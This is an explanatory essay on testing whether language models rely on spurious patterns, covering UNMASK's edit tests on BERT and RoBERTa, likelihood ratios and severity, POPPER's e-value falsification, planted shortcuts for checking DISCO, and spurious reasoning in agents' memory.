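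The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent. In the last row, about five in six pairs with the pattern are contradictions, so the odds are about 5 to 1. Without the pattern, the odds are about 1 to 2, so the ratio is about 10.

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns in BERT and six in RoBERTa, with the same patterns confirmed in each model for all three training seeds. The search was fairly stable too. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, its candidates included nine of the ten patterns.

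### How firm are the verdicts?

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this pattern is a poor example. Its published statistics correspond to only about six of the 1,500 held-out pairs. The editing test had 27 pairs for this pattern and 78 for the pattern with "there", which passed, yet the average fall was larger for this pattern.

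If the true effect is as large as the measured one, a test with 27 pairs would detect it only 34% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, and about 15% of the time at the 1% level that the researchers used. They report the 34% but still think the result fits a pattern that the models don't use, although it would fit about equally well with a pattern that the models do use.

The nine confirmations are also uncertain. When a pair contains several patterns, GPT-4o removes them together, so an effect attributed to one pattern can come from another. The pattern with "there" in the premise also requires "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, and BERT's prediction might depend only on that negation. Editing only the premise would help to show whether "there" has an effect of its own.

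Edits can also change the correct answer. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted edits for this task and found that five weakened the relationship between the sentences, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". If BERT correctly lowered its probability of a contradiction by 80 points for one edit in ten, that alone would produce an average fall of 8 points, about the same as the fall for negation. The researchers report no control edits, which would have helped to measure such effects. Comparing BERT with RoBERTa is a partial substitute. Faulty edits should have affected both models, but the edits that lowered BERT's probability for the pattern with "there" had almost no effect on RoBERTa's.

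The word-overlap patterns have better support, from a separate set of pairs called HANS. In these pairs, the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but often doesn't follow from it, as with "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". On pairs like this one, where the hypothesis doesn't follow, BERT was right only 9.5% of the time. The best method of retraining BERT to rely less on the confirmed patterns raised its overall accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. A model that had never relied on word overlap would have had much less to gain from this retraining.

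### Thirteen sentiment rules

The researchers also ran the program on two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, which the model classifies as positive or negative. Most of the patterns were lists of words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Thirteen occurred often enough to test with edits, and the program confirmed none of them. The edits changed BERT's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average.

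Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result. They argue that sentiment words are not shortcuts, because they express what the model is supposed to detect. But the test measures whether a pattern affects the model, and a legitimate clue should affect it too, so it would be very surprising if "terrible" had no effect on a sentiment classifier.

The edits suggest another explanation. GPT-4o had to remove the listed words from a negative review while keeping it negative. It was told not to use synonyms, but the automatic checks covered only the listed words and the correct label. Changing "a terrible film" to "a dreadful film" would therefore pass both checks and hardly change BERT's prediction, even if that prediction depended entirely on words of this kind.

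The paper's example of a successful edit to an MNLI pair shows that such substitutions can pass the program's check. In the original hypothesis, temples in Nepal may not take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style. GPT-4o rewrote it so that they "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The program recorded the negation as removed because its list includes "can't" but not "cannot".

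Nobody knows how often this happened in the film reviews, because the human check covered none of them. Even an edit without synonyms has to leave some other sign of the reviewer's opinion, such as "I wanted my money back". The result therefore shows at most that BERT doesn't need the listed words when the rest of the review conveys the same opinion. A better test would add "the hero has a terrible cold" to a positive review and use "the hero has a cold" as the control.

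### Are the rules true of language?

Even a perfect set of edits would test only whether the model relies on a pattern. Under the paper's formal definition, a feature is spurious if a label is more or less likely when the feature is present, which would include every useful feature. GPT-4o's instructions are narrower, covering only patterns that aren't essential to the task. But GPT-4o judges which patterns are essential, and no later step tests that judgement.

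The researchers also searched RewardBench2, a set of preferences between chatbot answers, without testing a model. When a prompt involved personal information, answers with a refusal phrase were much more likely to be preferred (odds ratio 161). The paper lists this correlation as spurious, but if the prompts asked for someone's private details, a good answer may have required a refusal.

Finding out whether negation goes with contradiction in language generally would require sentence pairs from other sources. The link might disappear in those pairs if it arose only because the people who wrote MNLI's contradictions often just added "not", but BERT's response to negation would be the same either way.

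### How passes add up

Suppose an analyst thinks that a model uses 10% of the candidate patterns. If a pattern passes a test, the *likelihood ratio* measures how much that should change the 10% estimate for that pattern. It is the chance that a pattern the model uses would pass, divided by the chance that an unused one would.

| Test | Used patterns that pass | Unused patterns that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a pass |
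|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association holds in held-out data | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
| Association survives resampling | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 24% |
| Edit changes the model's output | 90% | 10% | 9 | 74% |

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by the three ratios gives

(1/9) × 1.9 × 1.5 × 9 = 2.85

and odds of 2.85 to 1 are a probability of 2.85/3.85, or 74%. If the pattern passed the first two tests but failed the third, the last ratio would be 10%/90%, or 1/9, and the probability would fall to about 3%.

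Each row must describe patterns that have already passed the earlier tests. An unused pattern might pass the first test because it usually appears alongside one the model uses. If resampling preserves that link, unused patterns will pass the second test as often as used ones, so the second ratio is 1 and the final probability is 66%. Using a ratio of 1.5 would count the same evidence twice.

The starting probability also matters. If the model used only 1% of the candidates, the original three passes would raise the probability to just 21%. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) proposes judging a test by whether it can deliver the claimed reliability from a given starting point. Raising the probability from 10% to 95% would require a combined likelihood ratio of 171, compared with 26 in this example.

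### Severity

Deborah Mayo's approach doesn't assign probabilities to hypotheses. A hypothesis passes a test with *severity* only if it would probably have failed had it been false, as *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) explains. In the invented example, half of the unused patterns pass the held-out test, so passing it is weak evidence that a pattern is used. The editing test is much more severe because only a tenth of the unused patterns pass it.

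A test can be severe against one kind of error and useless against another. Held-out data, for example, can severely test whether a rule fits the training data by chance, but not whether it relies on a shortcut present in both the training and held-out data. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies severe testing to algorithms that predict something other than what their makers intended. Its procedure is meant to make such algorithms very likely to fail.

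Severity also applies to negative results. According to *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023), Mayo accepts a p-value that is not small as evidence that an effect is absent only if the test would probably have given a smaller one had the effect existed. The test with 27 pairs did not meet this standard. For the film reviews, more data would not have helped, because an edit that swaps in a synonym would hide the effect no matter how many reviews were tested.

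*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that there is no general way to calculate the probability of a result "if the hypothesis were false", because a hypothesis can be false in many ways, each giving the result a different probability. *Confirming the Null* (2024) adds that, as with "grue", any theory has rivals that predict the same result in a particular experiment. If a severe test had to rule out every such rival, no test would be severe. The practical answer is to say which errors a test would probably have caught and claim severity only against those.

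*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) describes another objection from critics, who point out that when every part of a theory must pass, each added part lowers the theory's chance of passing. A true theory with five independent parts, each with a 90% chance of passing, would pass all five tests only 59% of the time. A long series of tests can therefore reject many true rules unless each test is very sensitive.

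*Error and Inference* (2011) questions whether p-values are especially suited to measuring severity, and suggests that a Bayes factor might work as well. The likelihood ratios in the table are simple Bayes factors. For learned rules, the choice between p-values and Bayes factors matters less than having realistic figures for how often false rules pass the tests.

### Falsification with e-values

In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), Huang, Jin and colleagues present POPPER, a system that combines evidence from experiments chosen one at a time. It uses language models to test claims such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (an immune signal). It does this by testing the *null hypothesis*, the claim that the gene has no such effect. One language model proposes something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true,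 and another tests it on existing data and reports a p-value.

Stopping at the first good result would make false positives common. Someone who ran up to five independent tests, each with a 10% false-positive rate, would get at least one false positive 41% of the time. POPPER therefore converts each p-value into an *e-value*:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1

An e-value is like the payout on a £1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the average payout is at most £1. Someone who starts with £1 and keeps staking all their money on such bets would then have at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching £10. POPPER can therefore multiply the e-values, stop as soon as the product reaches 10, and keep the false-positive rate at or below 10%.

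The published figures for ZAP70 fit κ = ½:

| Experiment | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does its activity correlate with the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that affect its activity also affect the pathway? | None | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare mutations in it go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

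The third experiment produced no p-value. The published total implies that the system treated it as a p-value of 1, which halved the product.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on DiscoveryBench, which covers several sciences, and on two sets of hypotheses about genes that affect immune signals. They made false hypotheses by shuffling columns of the data.

| | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
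|---|---|---|---|
| False hypotheses accepted | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| True hypotheses accepted | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| False hypotheses accepted without a relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |

The relevance check rejects experiments that don't bear on the main hypothesis. The guarantee depends on this check and on the choice of language model, as well as on the arithmetic. With Claude Haiku 3.5 instead of Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. In an analysis of POPPER's failures, the most common cause was misinterpreting a p-value.

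As in the test of stability selection on shuffled genes, the error rates don't account for confounding. ZAP70 and many genes in the interleukin-2 pathway are active in T cells, a type of white blood cell. Tissues with more T cells therefore tend to show more activity in all these genes, whether or not ZAP70 regulates anything. The second experiment could give a tiny p-value even if the null hypothesis were true, which breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. Multiplying in more e-values with the same confounding would make a false conclusion look stronger.

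POPPER is designed to refute the null hypothesis rather than the scientist's own claim. An experiment that finds nothing lowers the product, but at worst the claim remains unvalidated. Its namesake, the philosopher Karl Popper, instead wanted scientists to look for results that would refute their own theories.

### Planting known shortcuts

To estimate how often a test misses a real shortcut, researchers need some cases with known answers, which they can create by adding shortcuts to the training data. Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) did this to check DISCO, a method that finds phrases a text classifier relies on. DISCO first looks for frequent phrases that go with one of the model's predictions. It then inserts each phrase into other texts the model is undecided about, and keeps the phrase if the model usually makes that same prediction.

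The researchers planted phrases such as "ike hurricane october precipitation" at the start of film reviews, mostly positive ones. They added phrases to 20% or 80% of the training texts, with 60% or 90% of the altered texts sharing a label. DISCO found every planted phrase in MultiRC, a set of questions about passages. When the phrases were both common and strongly linked to a label, it also found them in the other datasets except SST-2. A strong link to one label helped detection more than high frequency did.

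When a test misses a planted phrase, the result is hard to interpret unless someone has checked that the model learned the phrase. If BERT ignored a phrase planted in SST-2, DISCO was right not to report it. Adding the phrase to ordinary test reviews and comparing the predictions with and without it would show whether BERT had learned it.

Planted shortcuts may also be much easier to find than natural ones. The planted phrases had fixed wording, appeared in at least a fifth of the texts and had nothing to do with the rest of the review. The researchers also used DISCO to search only for unbroken sequences of words, the kind of pattern they had planted. By contrast, UNMASK's pattern with the odds ratio of 10.01 occurred in fewer than 1% of pairs, took several forms and often had some bearing on the meaning.

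This difference matters most when a rule fails a test. Suppose a test detects 95% of planted shortcuts but only 50% of natural ones, and wrongly flags 10% of patterns the model doesn't use. If a natural pattern has a 24% probability of being used before the test, a failure lowers that probability to 15%. Calculating it with the detection rate for planted shortcuts would wrongly give about 2%.

Researchers can instead use natural shortcuts that others have already documented. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa partly because earlier work had identified some of their shortcuts. But GPT-4o's training data may have described those shortcuts, so proposing them again doesn't show that it could find unknown ones. A planted phrase can't have appeared in earlier papers about the dataset. It would also help to plant some phrases equally often with every label, because reporting one of those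 would probably be a false alarm.

### Shortcuts in an agent's memory

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) combines tests in a different order. It studies AI agents (language models that carry out tasks in several steps) that store notes about past steps and retrieve them later. In one example, an agent has to heat food in a simulated house. The type of task causes the agent to retrieve notes that mention a microwave, and also makes "go to the microwave" the right action. The agent may then learn to go there whenever a note mentions a microwave, even when the task is different.

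The researchers start with a causal diagram of the agent's queries, notes, reasoning and actions. Arrows can't point backwards in time, and the records of each step supply further arrows. The program looks for pairs of variables that correlate even though no chain of arrows leads from one to the other. It sorts these pairs into three types, depending on whether the correlation comes from a recorded confounder, an unrecorded confounder or the selection of what to store.

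The diagram gives a reason for calling a correlation spurious, whereas UNMASK leaves that judgment to GPT-4o. But if the diagram omits a real effect of a note on an action, the program could wrongly attribute the correlation to an unrecorded confounder. The researchers check the candidates with further statistical tests, but no test can hold an unrecorded variable constant.

Memory made the agents more capable and also more prone to shortcuts. Adding the AriGraph memory system to the language model Qwen3.6-27B raised accuracy on household tasks from 51.9% to 86.2%. It also raised the rate of spurious reasoning from 7.3% to 77.4% in tests designed to trigger it with an unrecorded confounder. Comparing the agent with and without memory is a crude intervention because it removes every note at once. Deleting only the note about the microwave would show whether that note caused the action.

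The researchers developed CAMEL, which includes a perturbation test, to reduce the problem. The test represents each note as a list of numbers and finds directions along which notes vary more between steps than within a step. It treats these directions as irrelevant context and favors notes whose match with the agent's query doesn't depend on them.

For example, let the first number represent a note's content and the second the room where the agent wrote it. A note's score is the sum of the products of its numbers and the query's corresponding numbers. For the query (1, 1), note A (0.9, 0.1) scores 1.0 and note B (0.4, 0.8) scores 1.2, so an ordinary system ranks B first. Raising the query's second number by 0.5 adds only 0.05 to A's score but 0.4 to B's. CAMEL ranks A first because its score changes less.

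With Llama 4 and AriGraph, CAMEL raised accuracy on the household tasks from 71.6% to 83.2% and lowered spurious reasoning from unrecorded confounders from 61.8% to 42.5%, which is still high. The method can also misclassify useful information as context, such as whether the agent is holding a tomato, which changes between steps and affects what the agent should do next.

An agent's memory can also create the problem of repeated evidence shown in the earlier arithmetic. Suppose an agent that has to heat food goes to the microwave because a note mentions one, then writes a new note about going there. After ten rounds, it has ten more notes linking the task with the microwave. If the notes don't record whether the food got hot, they are evidence of the agent's habit but give no further reason to think the habit works.
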